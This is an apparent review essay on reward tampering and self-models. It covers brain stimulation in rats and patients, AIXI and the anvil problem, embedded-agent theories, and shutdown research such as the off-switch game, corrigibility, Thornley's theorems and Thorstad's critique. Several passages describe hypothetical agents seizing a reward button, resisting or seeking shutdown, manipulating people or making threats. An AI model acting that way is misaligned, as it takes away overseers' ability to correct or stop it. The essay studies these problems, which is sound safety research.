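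*Identical "feeding" and "rewarding" systems in the lateral hypothalamus of rats* (1962) reported that every animal that ate when the current was on also stimulated itself at a high rate. A later experiment suggests that the current made rats want food without liking it more. In 1991, Berridge and Valenstein watched rats' faces as they tasted sugar, since rats lick their lips at tastes they like and gape at tastes they dislike. The current that made the rats eat did not increase their signs of enjoyment, so it seems not to have caused both behaviors by making food taste better.

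Later experiments separated wanting from liking even further. Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge (2020), in *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain*, used light to stimulate neurons in rats' central amygdala. Rats that got the light with sugar pursued only sugar, and those that got it with cocaine pursued only cocaine. Others got it when they touched a rod that gave them a painful shock, and they kept returning to the rod. Nguyen and Berridge (2025), in *Wanting what hurts*, traced the effect to a narrower group of neurons and found that the rats would even cross a barrier to reach the rod.

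Warlow and colleagues found that the same stimulation did not attract the rats when paired with harmless, neutral things. This is hard to explain if the rats simply enjoyed the light and put up with the shock.

Human patients can describe the difference. In his 1963 paper *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*, the psychiatrist Robert Heath reported that two patients pressed at high rates for reasons other than pleasure. One kept choosing a site that irritated him because the current seemed to bring him close to recalling a memory. Berridge, commenting on Portenoy's patient for Chemical Mind, saw a "massive explanatory gap" between her not very pleasant experience and her intense desire to repeat it. The gap may be smaller than he suggests, since the original report calls her response pleasurable. But she wanted the stimulator taken away, which suggests that her desire for it had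 come to exceed any benefit she saw in it.

Portenoy's patient sought the electrical stimulation and also asked for help avoiding it. This complicates the third item on the checklist for tampering by foresight, that the agent must value the result. Anyone who knew only one of these facts about her would have misjudged what she would do next.

### Who controls the current

Many modern stimulators let patients adjust the current at home, but only within a range a clinician has set. That limit would stop a patient from turning a dial to the maximum, but not from misusing the control they still have. Mind Hacks mentions a 2005 case in which a man with Parkinson's disease got a morphine-like feeling just from switching his device on and off.

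Closed-loop devices record brain activity and adjust the stimulation automatically, so patients don't control it with a button. In 2021 Katherine Scangos and colleagues reported treating a woman's severe depression with such a device, which stimulated a region that includes part of the reward system when it detected activity linked to her symptoms. In February 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration approved Medtronic's adaptive system for Parkinson's disease.

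Stimulation can't reinforce button presses if there is no button, but the brain activity that triggers the device could become more frequent if rewarding stimulation always followed it. People can learn some control over their own brain signals from feedback, so a patient might learn to trigger the device without knowing it. This is a conjecture, but it follows from the same principle as the rat in the corner. A daily limit on stimulation would guard against this kind of learning.

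### Which features carry over to artificial learners

The same basic mechanism, trial and error without a model of the reward channel, also works in artificial learners. In training experiments, some have learned to alter their own feedback. As with the rats, the outcome depends on which actions the designers have connected to the reward.

The split between wanting and liking also has a counterpart in reinforcement learning, where the reward is a number that changes future behaviour and the calculation contains no term for pleasure. A machine might therefore tamper with its reward signal even if it cannot enjoy anything.

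Many of the limits on self-stimulation in animals are biological. Rats get tired and sleep. Hunger raised their pressing rates at some sites. At one site in the caudate nucleus, a castrated rat stopped responding as its hormone levels fell and started again after a testosterone injection. An artificial learner has no fatigue, hunger or hormones unless its designers build in something similar. It also cannot starve while it collects reward, although it may neglect the task its owner cares about.

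The largest difference is that the signal can motivate an animal as soon as it arrives, as well as train it, whereas reward only trains a standard artificial learner. The amygdala stimulation, for example, drew rats towards the rod while the experiment was still running. Once an artificial network's training stops, a higher reward doesn't affect its behaviour unless the reward is also one of its inputs. A trained network might still plan to raise its reward if it had come to value reward for its own sake, but some theorists argue that a learner need not come to value it this way.

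## Theories of agents that leave their own hardware out of their model

Rats and robots have limited memory and little time to think, so when one of them shows no sign of representing a part of itself, it can be hard to tell whether the part was too difficult to learn about or not worth learning about. Theorists avoid this ambiguity by studying ideal learners with unlimited computing power. The best known is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. Even AIXI's model cannot include the computer that makes its decisions. More data or faster hardware would not change this, because the omission comes from how the theory defines an agent.

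### How AIXI chooses an action

AIXI treats the world as a hidden computer program. The program takes the agent's actions as input and returns percepts, each made up of an observation and a reward. AIXI considers every possible program and discards any that would have returned different percepts from the ones it has received. The remaining programs get weights that favour short ones. AIXI then picks the action with the highest expected total reward, on the assumption that it will also pick the best action at every later step. Demski and Garrabrant write the rule as

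$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \dots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \dots + r_m] \sum_{q:\,U(q,\,a_1 \dots a_m) = o_1 r_1 \dots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Here k is the present step and m is the last step that counts. The letters a, o and r stand for actions, observations and rewards. U is a universal Turing machine (an idealised computer that can run any program), q is a program for U, and ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits. The last sum adds the weights of all programs that turn the actions $a_1 \dots a_m$ into exactly the percepts $o_1 r_1 \dots o_m r_m$. The square brackets contain the total reward from step k to step m. The alternating max and sum signs describe planning backwards from step m. At each step, the agent averages over the percepts that might follow each action and picks the best action, then does the same for the step before.

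Suppose AIXI controls the household robot. In one program, every wrapper in the bin earns a point. Another program is identical except for a rule that wrappers earn nothing on Fridays. If the rule takes three extra bits, the second program starts with an eighth of the first one's weight. But if the wrappers earn nothing one Friday, AIXI discards the shorter program and keeps the longer one.

Nobody can build AIXI, because it would need to know what every program outputs, including programs that run for ever without outputting anything. A computable version called AIXItl considers only programs with length up to l and running time up to t. Demski and Garrabrant note that AIXI does reasonably well in all computable environments under some assumptions, but its behaviour depends on the choice of U. In pure prediction, a different U changes the error bounds only by a constant. Leike and Hutter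 (2015) point out in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that nobody has a comparable theorem for AIXI, and describe choices of U that make it misbehave drastically.

### Where the boundary lies

In the formula, AIXI's actions are inputs to each program q, so no program has to explain where they come from. The max signs fix how AIXI will choose at every later step. Events in the world can therefore change what AIXI observes and what its actions achieve, but not how it chooses. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons without supposing that the game is simulating the player. Demski and Garrabrant call such agents dualistic.

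AIXI could still learn a lot about the robot. The length of the arm, the state of the battery and the angle of the camera all affect its percepts, so programs that describe them correctly will predict better. AIXI could learn about the reward channel in the same way. Bensinger (2014), in *The Problem with AIXI*, expects that an AIXI trained by people with a reward button would eventually learn about those people and find that its best policy was to seize the button. An agent could therefore meet all three conditions for tampering by foresight (representing the channel, being able to affect it and valuing the result) even if its model left out the computer that produces its decisions.

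### The anvil problem

The online entry *Anvil Problem* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, predicting that AIXI and its computable version would both eventually "drop an anvil on their own heads just to see what happens". He thinks neither agent can represent an outside event changing its computations.

Bensinger develops the argument as a dialogue with Xia, an invented defender of AIXI. Xia suggests pointing a scanner at the agent's own transistors so that it can learn how its hardware works. Bensinger answers that AIXI would only learn to predict the scanner's readings. It would still plan as if its future actions would be based on correctly updated memories, even if the readings implied that its memory chip was about to burn out.

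AIXI bases its expectations about what follows the anvil's fall on what it has seen before. If it has always been in a laboratory, it will probably expect to go on seeing the laboratory. If grit on the lens has sometimes blurred the picture, it might expect a clearer view once the camera is gone. Its hypotheses include programs that return only zero reward after the anvil falls, but such a program needs an extra rule for an event that has never happened. Bensinger therefore expects simpler programs, in which percepts continue much as before, to outweigh it.

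Xia next proposes training the robot to fear danger by having a person reduce its reward a little whenever it lifts an anvil or approaches a cliff. Bensinger objects that the robot would learn what its trainers consider dangerous, which may not match what is dangerous. It might notice that punishments come only when somebody's hand is near the button, and test whether the cliff is safe when nobody is there. Small punishments on the way to the edge also don't rule out a large reward at the bottom.

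Xia's better proposal is to expose AIXI to a lot of mild damage under supervision. Holding a magnet against one fuse would slow the right arm, holding it against another would have a different effect, and over time AIXI would build an accurate model of its hardware. Bensinger replies that this teaches AIXI little about damage that also erases its memory of the damage. That is a fair objection, but it applies only to some kinds of damage. An agent that had learned how dozens of small faults affect its movements would have some basis for predicting the effect of a large one.

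AIXI's defenders also say that any agent that learns from experience, not just AIXI, can make a fatal mistake before it has had the relevant experience. Young children would do so more often if their parents didn't stop them. According to a comment under *The Problem with AIXI*, Hutter doubts that the anvil problem will matter in practice, because a robot can learn a model of its hardware by watching its own hand through its camera, except perhaps for the part that produces and stores its actions.

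The anvil would hit the computer that AIXI leaves out of its model. Cole Wyeth has proposed a repair that relies on early, harmless signs of damage. For example, engineers might interfere with the robot's computer so that the robot turns left when AIXI's rule would have chosen right. Ordinary AIXI takes its past actions from the record, which shows a left turn, so it learns only what left turns lead to. The repaired agent ignores the record and recalculates what it would have chosen at each past step. It calculates that it would have chosen right, but the camera shows that the robot went left, so a good hypothesis has to explain the difference. After enough episodes like this, the shortest explanation will involve the physics of the computer, and the agent can predict that crushing the computer would permanently stop its choices from controlling the robot.

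The fly with the rotated head made the same kind of comparison, between the movement it had commanded and the movement it saw. Wyeth proved that if a computable process corrupts the repaired agent's actions, the agent earns as much reward as ordinary AIXI would in a world where the corruption was one of the rules. The result assumes that the agent recalculates its past choices exactly, which no physical machine could do. An approximate version might mistake its own earlier, cruder calculations for interference. To learn about the anvil in time, the agent would also need to see its own movements, and somebody would have to supply the harmless interference before the agent could reach an anvil.

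Yudkowsky's prediction therefore looks too strong. Nobody has proved that AIXI would destroy its computer. The formula does show that AIXI lacks the most direct reason not to do so, and that its safety would depend on its training and on which programs U happens to make short.

### A world that contains the agent

Demski and Garrabrant contrast two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game from outside it, just as AIXI acts on its environment from outside. Emmy is an embedded agent, meaning that she lives inside the world she is trying to change. Two of the difficulties she faces are directly relevant to self-models.

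One difference is that Alexei can store a complete description of every game he might be playing, while Emmy is smaller than her world and so cannot store even one exact description of it. Bayesian learning starts with a collection of possible worlds and rules out those that conflict with the evidence. If the real world was never in the collection, many of the theorems that guarantee good predictions no longer apply. A robot's exact model of its room would have to include the robot's own computer, and therefore the model itself.

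AIXI has infinite resources but has a similar problem. It considers only computable worlds, and none of them can contain AIXI because AIXI is not computable. AIXItl is computable, but its running time is too long for its own hypotheses to include it. It considers programs of up to l bits with a running time of up to t, while its own running time is roughly $t \cdot 2^l$. Even if l were only 20, AIXItl would run about a million times longer than any program it could consider.

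These limits matter more for guarantees than for everyday competence. The robot arm that detected its own unplugged motor used a network far simpler than a full physical description of the arm. An agent can also treat whatever it cannot predict as random noise and still get most things right, but it loses any general guarantee about which of its errors will be harmless.

Emmy's other difficulty is that she is made of parts, and of the same material as everything around her, while Alexei can think of himself as a single thing that never changes. Emmy can therefore improve herself, but she can also damage herself or change her goals by mistake. The household robot's goal of putting litter in the bin might be stored in a few memory cells, and anything that can write to those cells can change the goal. Demski and Garrabrant ask, but do not answer, how such an agent could be sure that a change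 to itself was an improvement.

### Putting the agent on the world's own tape

One response is to drop the boundary altogether. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, do this in two stages.

In the first stage, the environment can rewrite the agent. At each step the agent's current program proposes a next program, but the environment determines which program the agent actually gets. The two differ only if something interferes, such as an engineer installing an update or a fault corrupting the memory. Unlike AIXI, such an agent can in principle predict that people will give it new sensors or more efficient code. However, its computation still runs on an unlimited computer outside the world.

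The second stage removes that computer, and the environment carries out the agent's computations too. Orseau and Ring picture the world as a Turing machine with several tapes, one of which holds the agent. The machine reads and writes this tape like any other. The value of a history is then

$$V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\,\big[\gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\big]$$

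where $\pi_t$ is the content of the agent's part of the world at step t, $\pi_{<t}$ is its content at all earlier steps, ρ is the probability that the world will put it in that state, u is a score between 0 and 1, and $\gamma_t$ sets how much step t counts. There is no max sign in this formula. After the start, everything the agent does is just something that happens in the world. The only choice left belongs to the programmers, who look for the initial program, of at most a given length, with the highest value.

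Orseau and Ring give the example of an agent in a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The score is 1 as long as a pattern called the agent's "heart" stays intact. Small moving patterns called gliders can drift in and destroy it. The best initial program is the arrangement of cells that keeps the heart intact longest on average.

An anvil is no longer a special problem in this theory, because it changes cells like anything else. But the theory assumes a good estimate of ρ, the behaviour of the whole world, and gives no method for finding the best program. It also doesn't establish that the best program would contain a self-model. Orseau and Ring note that the score need not appear anywhere inside the program. A heart might survive behind a thick enough wall without a self-model, just as the brittle star robot kept crawling without registering that it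 had lost an arm.

Another drawback is that in a world that can read the agent's code, no learner can do as well as every other learner everywhere, because for any given agent there is a world that gives it no reward and gives all other agents full reward. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that a framework with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence. MIRI's *New paper* (2014) reports Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares's finding that an agent reasoning naively about its future versions may put off an important task forever.

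### Predicting one's own actions

Wyeth and Hutter try a smaller change. AIXI's programs take actions as input and return percepts. In their version, joint AIXI, each program has to produce the whole sequence of actions and percepts. The agent still chooses its actions by planning, but its model must now account for them too.

Its own actions thereby become evidence. If h is the history so far and a is the latest action, the weight of program i becomes

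$$w_i(h,a) = \frac{w_i\,\nu_i(h,a)}{\sum_j w_j\,\nu_j(h,a)}$$

where $w_i$ is the program's starting weight and $\nu_i(h,a)$ is the probability it gave to the history and the action together. Take two programs that are level until the robot turns left. If one gave that turn a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1, their weights are now 0.9 and 0.1. In ordinary AIXI the turn itself would have changed nothing. Joint AIXI could in principle learn about its own computer in this way. If overheating made the robot turn left more often, programs that linked heat to left turns would gain weight.

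The drawback appears in a very simple world, where the agent chooses 0 or 1 and its reward is always the number it has just chosen. Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some infinite sequences of actions, joint AIXI never becomes reliably confident of this pattern. The probability it gives to the whole run of percepts sinks towards zero, while ordinary AIXI's stays above a fixed positive number. To stay above such a number, a predictor has to keep reducing its remaining doubt. If it stayed 99% sure of every percept, it would give 1,000 correct ones in a row a joint probability of only about 0.00004.

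Wyeth and Hutter's proof assumes that an adversary picks the actions, in a sequence that no computer program could generate. They assume this because AIXI's choices are harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so the theory guarantees little about how well AIXI will predict them. A working joint AIXI would pick its own actions and might never produce a harmful sequence. Wyeth and Hutter say they do not know whether it would learn to behave well in reasonable environments.

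They also prove that, in worlds without randomness, the failure disappears if the probabilities of the possible next symbols are rescaled to add up to one. Without rescaling, they can add up to less than one because a program may stop producing output. Together, the two results imply that in the copying world, joint AIXI keeps reserving some probability for the sequence ending, rather than coming to expect the wrong reward. Some theorists also represent death in AIXI this way. Whether rescaling removes the failure in worlds with randomness is still an open question.

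A more thorough solution is to give the agent hypotheses rich enough to include itself, but self-reference makes this difficult. Suppose a device could predict the output of any program, including programs that use the device. Someone could then write a program that uses the device to predict whether it will print 0 or 1, then prints the other, so either prediction would be wrong. A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that can answer at random in such cases. The program then prints 1 half the time, which is consistent with the oracle's answers. In 2015, researchers at MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used this idea to construct a version of AIXI that is no harder to compute than the worlds in its hypotheses. This version can learn to predict its own actions, so there is no need to treat them as an adversary's.

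Wyeth and Hutter consider using reflective oracles an excellent approach, partly because at least one such oracle can be approximated by a program whose answers eventually settle. The main limitation, which they call serious, is that the agent still has unlimited computing power, so it isn't clear what the theory implies about an agent that improves its own hardware or code. There are also many possible reflective oracles, and no obvious reason to prefer one.

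*Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2023) introduced another variant, Self-AIXI, which is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment. It plans only one step ahead and relies on predictions of what it will do after that. The theory assumes that an optimal policy is among those the agent considers, and that the agent and the environment are independent. The second assumption fits a robot poorly, because its choices and surroundings depend on the same battery.

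Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, drop the independence assumption. Their agents hold beliefs about whole universes, each of which describes the agent's behaviour and its surroundings together. The predictions converge on the truth if the agent initially gave the real universe a positive probability, a condition called a grain of truth. This condition is hard to meet when several such agents interact. Adding one agent's policy to another's hypotheses changes the second agent's policy, which must then be added to the first agent's hypotheses, and so on. Meulemans and colleagues prove that there is a predictor that can reason consistently about universes containing agents that use the same predictor. They call it the Reflective Universal Inductor and offer it as an alternative to reflective oracles.

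Meulemans and colleagues mainly study cooperation. Two copies of their agent can cooperate in a game where standard theory recommends betrayal, because each takes its own choice as evidence of what the other will do. Similar reasoning might help an agent learn about its own hardware. Bensinger points out that people learn about their own mortality by watching others, and that AIXI can't do this because its model doesn't include it among the agents it observes. An agent that expects similar machines to behave similarly could watch someone switch off another robot and conclude that the same could happen to it. Meulemans and colleagues did not set out to show this, but their framework allows it.

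An agent's first experiment could still be fatal. The convergence theorem concerns predictions of what happens under the policy the agent actually follows, and it holds only in the long run, so it does not protect an agent that drops the anvil early on.

### Agents that do meet evidence about their bodies

AIXI's model of the world excludes its own computer by definition. What a trained neural network represents depends instead on its data and on what helped during training. The robots described earlier observed their own arms, detected when their joints locked, and adjusted. The anvil problem therefore doesn't show that a trained agent can't represent its own hardware.

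The boundary survives in how people train agents, though. Miles (2021), in *Markov Decision Processes with Embedded Agents*, lists conditions under which reinforcement learning fully applies. They include that nothing can destroy the agent, that its sensors and motors stay the same, that other agents can neither see nor change its learning algorithm, and that no single action can reduce its future reward by more than a small amount. A household robot could violate all of these. Miles built small test worlds in which events could change an agent's sensors, motors or learning process. Standard methods failed to converge on several of them. His own algorithm learned some of the worlds, but only under ideal conditions.

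Training in simulation can also mislead an agent about damage. LocoFormer's memory carried over from a fall to the next attempt, which is useful for learning to walk. But if every crash in training is followed by another attempt with a working body, the agent gets no evidence that some crashes do permanent damage. This would be a learned version of the anvil problem, and designers could reduce it by including permanent damage in the simulation. This is a conjecture that none of these studies tested.

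Large pretrained models, the basis of many current AI agents, may be closer to the newer theories than to AIXI. Meulemans and colleagues point out that these models predict actions and percepts together, as their embedded agents do. Such a model can also learn from text, without experiencing it, that computers stop when unplugged. But developers usually train these models further by reinforcement learning, which uses the predictor mainly as a starting point for the policy. The resulting agent may no longer choose its actions by predicting what will happen to it, even if it can describe what happens to an unplugged computer.

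## Theories of agents that foresee being switched off

AIXI's model leaves out the computer that makes its decisions, but AIXI can still predict that its percepts will stop. Being able to predict this may be enough to give an agent a reason to prevent it or cause it.

### Death as missing probability

Some of AIXI's hypotheses may stop producing percepts. Suppose the household robot drives towards the stairs, and one hypothesis gives a probability of 0.5 to a view of the landing, 0.3 to a view of the ceiling and nothing to any other percept. These add up to only 0.8. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing 0.2 as the chance that the agent dies, meaning that it receives no more percepts and takes no more actions. In symbols, the chance of death after history h and action a is

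$$L_\nu(h, a) = 1 - \sum_e \nu(e \mid h, a)$$

where ν is the hypothesis and e runs over the possible percepts.

Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that maximises total reward will treat death, modelled as a future with no percepts, exactly like a state in which it gets zero reward for ever. The agent multiplies each possible reward by its probability and adds up the results, and both futures add nothing to the total. They point out that an agent can therefore reason effectively about death without explicitly representing it.

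Because death has a fixed value of zero, subtracting a constant from every reward can make the robot seek death instead of avoiding it. Suppose the robot earns 0.6 points per step, and each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. Carrying on for ever is worth 0.6 / (1 − 0.9) = 6, so the robot avoids death. If the designers subtract 1 from every reward, carrying on is worth −0.4 / (1 − 0.9) = −4, so the robot seeks death, which is still worth 0. Subtracting a constant would normally leave the robot's choices unchanged. It would do so here too if the designers added an explicit death state and subtracted 1 from its reward as well, because death would then be worth −10, less than carrying on.

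Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safeguard, so that an agent would destroy itself once it became capable enough to find a way. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would be dangerous. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) similarly propose an AI whose only final goal is to be shut down. Such an AI might manipulate people into shutting it down, but Goldstein and Robinson argue that designers can overcome this problem.

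An agent that does not know its environment has to estimate the risk of death from experience, but it has survived everything it has experienced. Suppose it starts by giving equal probability to two hypotheses, which are identical except that one includes a 10% chance of death at every step. Each time the agent survives a step, the odds of the risky hypothesis fall by a factor of 0.9. After 20 steps it gives that hypothesis a probability of about 11%, and after 50 steps about 0.5%. Only its own death would be evidence for the risky hypothesis, and it cannot learn from that. Martin and colleagues prove that if AIXI keeps surviving, its estimate of the chance of death falls towards zero, whatever the true risk. If the risk really is 10%, though, few agents become this overconfident, because only about one in 200 survives 50 steps.

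The agent's growing confidence also applies only to what it has done. In one of their examples, one action is always safe and the other amounts to jumping off a cliff. The agent never jumps, so its experience is equally consistent with a deadly cliff and a harmless one, and it still believes that a jump might kill it.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, question whether missing probability should mean death. A hypothesis that stops making predictions may be a poor predictor, and the world may carry on. They propose treating the missing probability as ignorance about what comes next, and study a rule that assumes the worst continuation the reward range allows. If rewards run from 0 to 1, the worst continuation is zero for ever, and the result is the same as before. If they run from −1 to 0, the worst is −1 for ever. In the robot's case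 that is worth −10, so it would rather carry on at −4, and the shift in rewards no longer makes it seek death.

This rule isn't always the more cautious one. In another of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, an agent can get a reward of 1 per step safely, or 2 per step with a 50% chance each time that the interaction ends. The steps have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always playing safe is worth 1. Always taking the risk is worth 2/3 if missing probability is treated as death. If it is treated as ignorance, the worst continuation still gives 1 per step, because no lower reward exists, so the risky policy is worth 4/3, more than the safe one. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to match a real chance of death, but they concede that ignorance does not by itself justify pessimism. An ideal agent's attitude to its own end can therefore depend on a mathematical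 convention that its designers chose for other reasons.

### The off-switch game

These agents treat an owner's decision to switch them off the same way as any other cause of shutdown, such as a lightning strike. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that instead treats the owner's decision as information. The robot aims to do what is best for its owner but is uncertain what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait while the owner decides whether to switch it off.

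Suppose the household robot finds a pile of papers on the floor. Binning them is worth +10 to the owner if they are rubbish (probability 0.6) and −20 if they are tax records (probability 0.4). Binning them at once is therefore worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and if the robot switches itself off, that is worth 0. If the robot waits, a well-informed owner lets it bin the rubbish and stops it from binning the records, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

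Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person is rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether its plan is good or bad. The benefit shrinks as the robot becomes more confident in its plan. If the robot is 90% sure that the papers are rubbish, acting at once is worth 7 and waiting is worth 9.

The result also depends on how often the owner chooses wrongly. The paper models an owner whose mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise, but a fixed error rate is easier to work with. With the original odds, the robot should wait if that rate is below about 43%. When the robot is 90% sure, the limit falls to about 18%. If it is certain of what the owner wants, any chance of error is a reason not to wait. Not waiting may be the right policy in some cases. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car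 taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off.

A later version of the game supports this trade-off. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), a robot facing a person of limited rationality leaves its switch alone only if it is uncertain about the person's preferences.

Designers can't simply make the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then choose badly among its options. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this problem grows with the number of actions available. Their game also makes the person the robot's only source of information. With another source, the robot might disable the switch, learn what it needed to know and then decide for itself.

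A more basic problem is that the robot may be uncertain about the wrong things. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes cases in which a programming error in the range of possible reward functions removes the incentive to obey a shutdown command. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) gives an earlier example of this problem. An agent told to maximise people's internal satisfaction may be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better, and investigate. But it would still resist anyone who tried to turn it off to stop it from drugging people, because it has no doubt about the goal itself.

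### Corrigibility

Soares and colleagues call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it. At a minimum, they say, a corrigible system must meet these conditions:

1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, or at least reports that they have broken.
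4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it changes itself or builds new systems.

They then try to write a utility function for the simplest case, an agent with a shutdown button. The function should make the agent shut down when someone presses the button, give it no reason to prevent or to cause a press, make it build only successors that also shut down when the button is pressed, and otherwise leave it to pursue its normal goal. Nayebi (2026) still uses these five requirements to define corrigibility.

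The obvious approach is to reward the agent for shutting down when someone presses the off button, but the right reward is hard to set. Suppose normal operation is worth 10, the reward for shutting down is c, and there is a 50% chance of a press. The agent can lower that chance to 10% or raise it to 90%, but doing either reduces the value of normal operation to 9. On average, leaving the button alone is worth 5 + 0.5c, trying to prevent a press is worth 8.1 + 0.1c, and trying to cause one is worth 0.9 + 0.9c. The agent therefore tries to prevent a press if c is below 7.75 and to cause one if c is above 10.25. If interfering didn't reduce the value of normal operation, the agent would leave the button alone only if c were exactly 10.

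Soares and colleagues prove more generally that an agent has an incentive to prevent a button press if the reward for shutdown is too low, and to cause one if the reward is too high. In the second case, an agent that can't reach its own button might do something harmful to make people press it. They also reject adding penalties for deception or for blocking the button, because an agent that still gains from resisting would look for a method the penalties don't cover. They think it unwise to build a system that runs such a search, even if the search is likely to fail. None of the proposals they examined met all their requirements.

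### Thornley's theorems

Soares and colleagues' argument applies to agents that maximise expected utility. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, reaches a similar conclusion from weaker assumptions. The agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. According to Thornley's first theorem, an agent that prefers what follows when the button stays unpressed will reliably try to prevent a press, and one that prefers what follows a press will reliably try to cause one.

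The theorem has six conditions, most of them ordinary requirements of consistency. For example, the agent must think at least one step ahead and prefer a higher chance of a better outcome. The most contestable condition is that the agent cares whether it has tried to manipulate the button only because of the consequences. Designers could train it to dislike such attempts in themselves, but Thornley doubts that they could be sure the aversion was general enough. An agent trained not to block the button might still build a decoy, make threats or talk people out of pressing it.

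The theorem would not apply to an agent with no preference about the button, but Thornley's second theorem suggests that such agents are rare. For example, an agent that always prefers to discover more facts might have no preference between a short run and a long run with three facts each. If its preferences are complete, meaning that it can rank any two outcomes or count them as exactly equal, adding one fact to either run makes it prefer that run. With zero to five facts possible in each run, there are 36 pairs of a short and a long run, and the agent can lack a preference in at most six of them.

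His third theorem addresses the hope that an agent won't interfere with the shutdown button because it would have to give up too much. Suppose the agent would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, and gains nothing from merely running for an extra step. It will then give up 50 facts at the first step to avoid shutdown and discover 101 at the second. The more patient an agent is, the more it will give up to control the button, and an agent without patience would not be very useful.

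### An agent that is neutral about how long it runs

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes dropping the assumption that preferences are complete. He would train agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. They would have no preference between a short run and a long one, however good or bad either became. People have milder gaps in their preferences. For example, someone may choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but always choose mint with chocolate chips over plain mint.

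In his main example, an agent that wants only paperclips can allow shutdown or resist it. If it resists, it gives up one paperclip but is more likely to run longer.

| Option | Paperclips if it runs for one step | Paperclips if it runs for two steps | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 (probability 0.9) | 3 (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 (probability 0.1) | 2 (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

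An ordinary paperclip maximiser resists shutdown because resisting gives more paperclips on average. Thornley's agent instead compares the options separately for each length of time it might run. Allowing shutdown gives 1 paperclip instead of 0 if it runs for a short time, and 3 instead of 2 if it runs for a long time, so the agent allows it. Thornley calls this property neutrality, meaning that the agent never gives up anything it values just to change how long it is likely to run.

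This looks like a familiar mistake. A driver might refuse to pay someone $10 to protect the car, reasoning that the money is wasted whether or not the windscreen ends up smashed, even though paying makes a smashed windscreen much less likely. Thornley answers that the driver prefers paying and keeping the windscreen intact to saving the money and having it smashed, whereas his agent has no such preference between a long run and a short one.

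The proof covers only resistance that has some downside for the agent. It also assumes that the agent gives a nonzero probability to every possible run length, whichever option it chooses. Thornley thinks competent agents will do so, because an agent that updates its beliefs in the standard way can never come to accept something it once gave zero probability. To train the preference gap, he and his co-authors gave simple agents less reward for repeatedly choosing runs of the same length, and they report that this worked well.

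### Thorstad's criticism

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that these arguments show much less than they would need to in order to strengthen the case that AI threatens human survival. They would need to show that it is hard to build a competent agent that shuts down on request when its actions would otherwise cause a catastrophe.

Thorstad argues that a general tendency towards self-preservation is not enough. Staying on may serve one of an agent's goals but conflict with others, such as respect for what people want, and a catastrophe would frustrate many goals. He objects that Thornley's first theorem describes what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to stop. His dog prefers to eat something disgusting that it finds on a walk, but once told to drop it, the dog prefers to drop it. A shutdown request similarly gives an agent new information, because it suggests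 that carrying on may do serious harm. An agent that cares about human preferences will also care whether it has defied a request, which violates Thornley's condition that it be indifferent to having manipulated the button.

Thorstad makes a similar objection to a 2023 theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar. They assume that a trained agent is equally likely to have learned any reward function that fits its training. For every such function that favours shutdown in a new situation, they can construct others that favour staying on, so shutdown looks unlikely. Thorstad replies that learning does not work this way. An AI model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one, even if its training included no albino snakes.

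He is right that the theorems are conditional and do not show that agents threaten human survival. But his reply about requests relies on the same assumption as the off-switch game, that the agent treats a person's decision as evidence about what it should do. An agent that is sure of its goal, or unsure about the wrong things, may learn from a request only that somebody intends to stop it. So the disagreement is largely about what trained agents come to value, which proofs can't settle.

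Thorstad's other complaint is that the remedies make agents less useful. In 2026 Carissa Cullen, Thornley and others reported training agents to collect coins on a small grid, where pressing a button extended the game. In Thorstad's version, a game lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses the button. An ordinary agent presses it and collects both coins. A neutral agent chooses at random between a short game and a long one, and would still do so if the long game offered a thousand coins. Cullen and her co-authors measure usefulness by comparing an agent only with the best possible result for a game of the same length, and they recognise that this differs from counting the coins collected.

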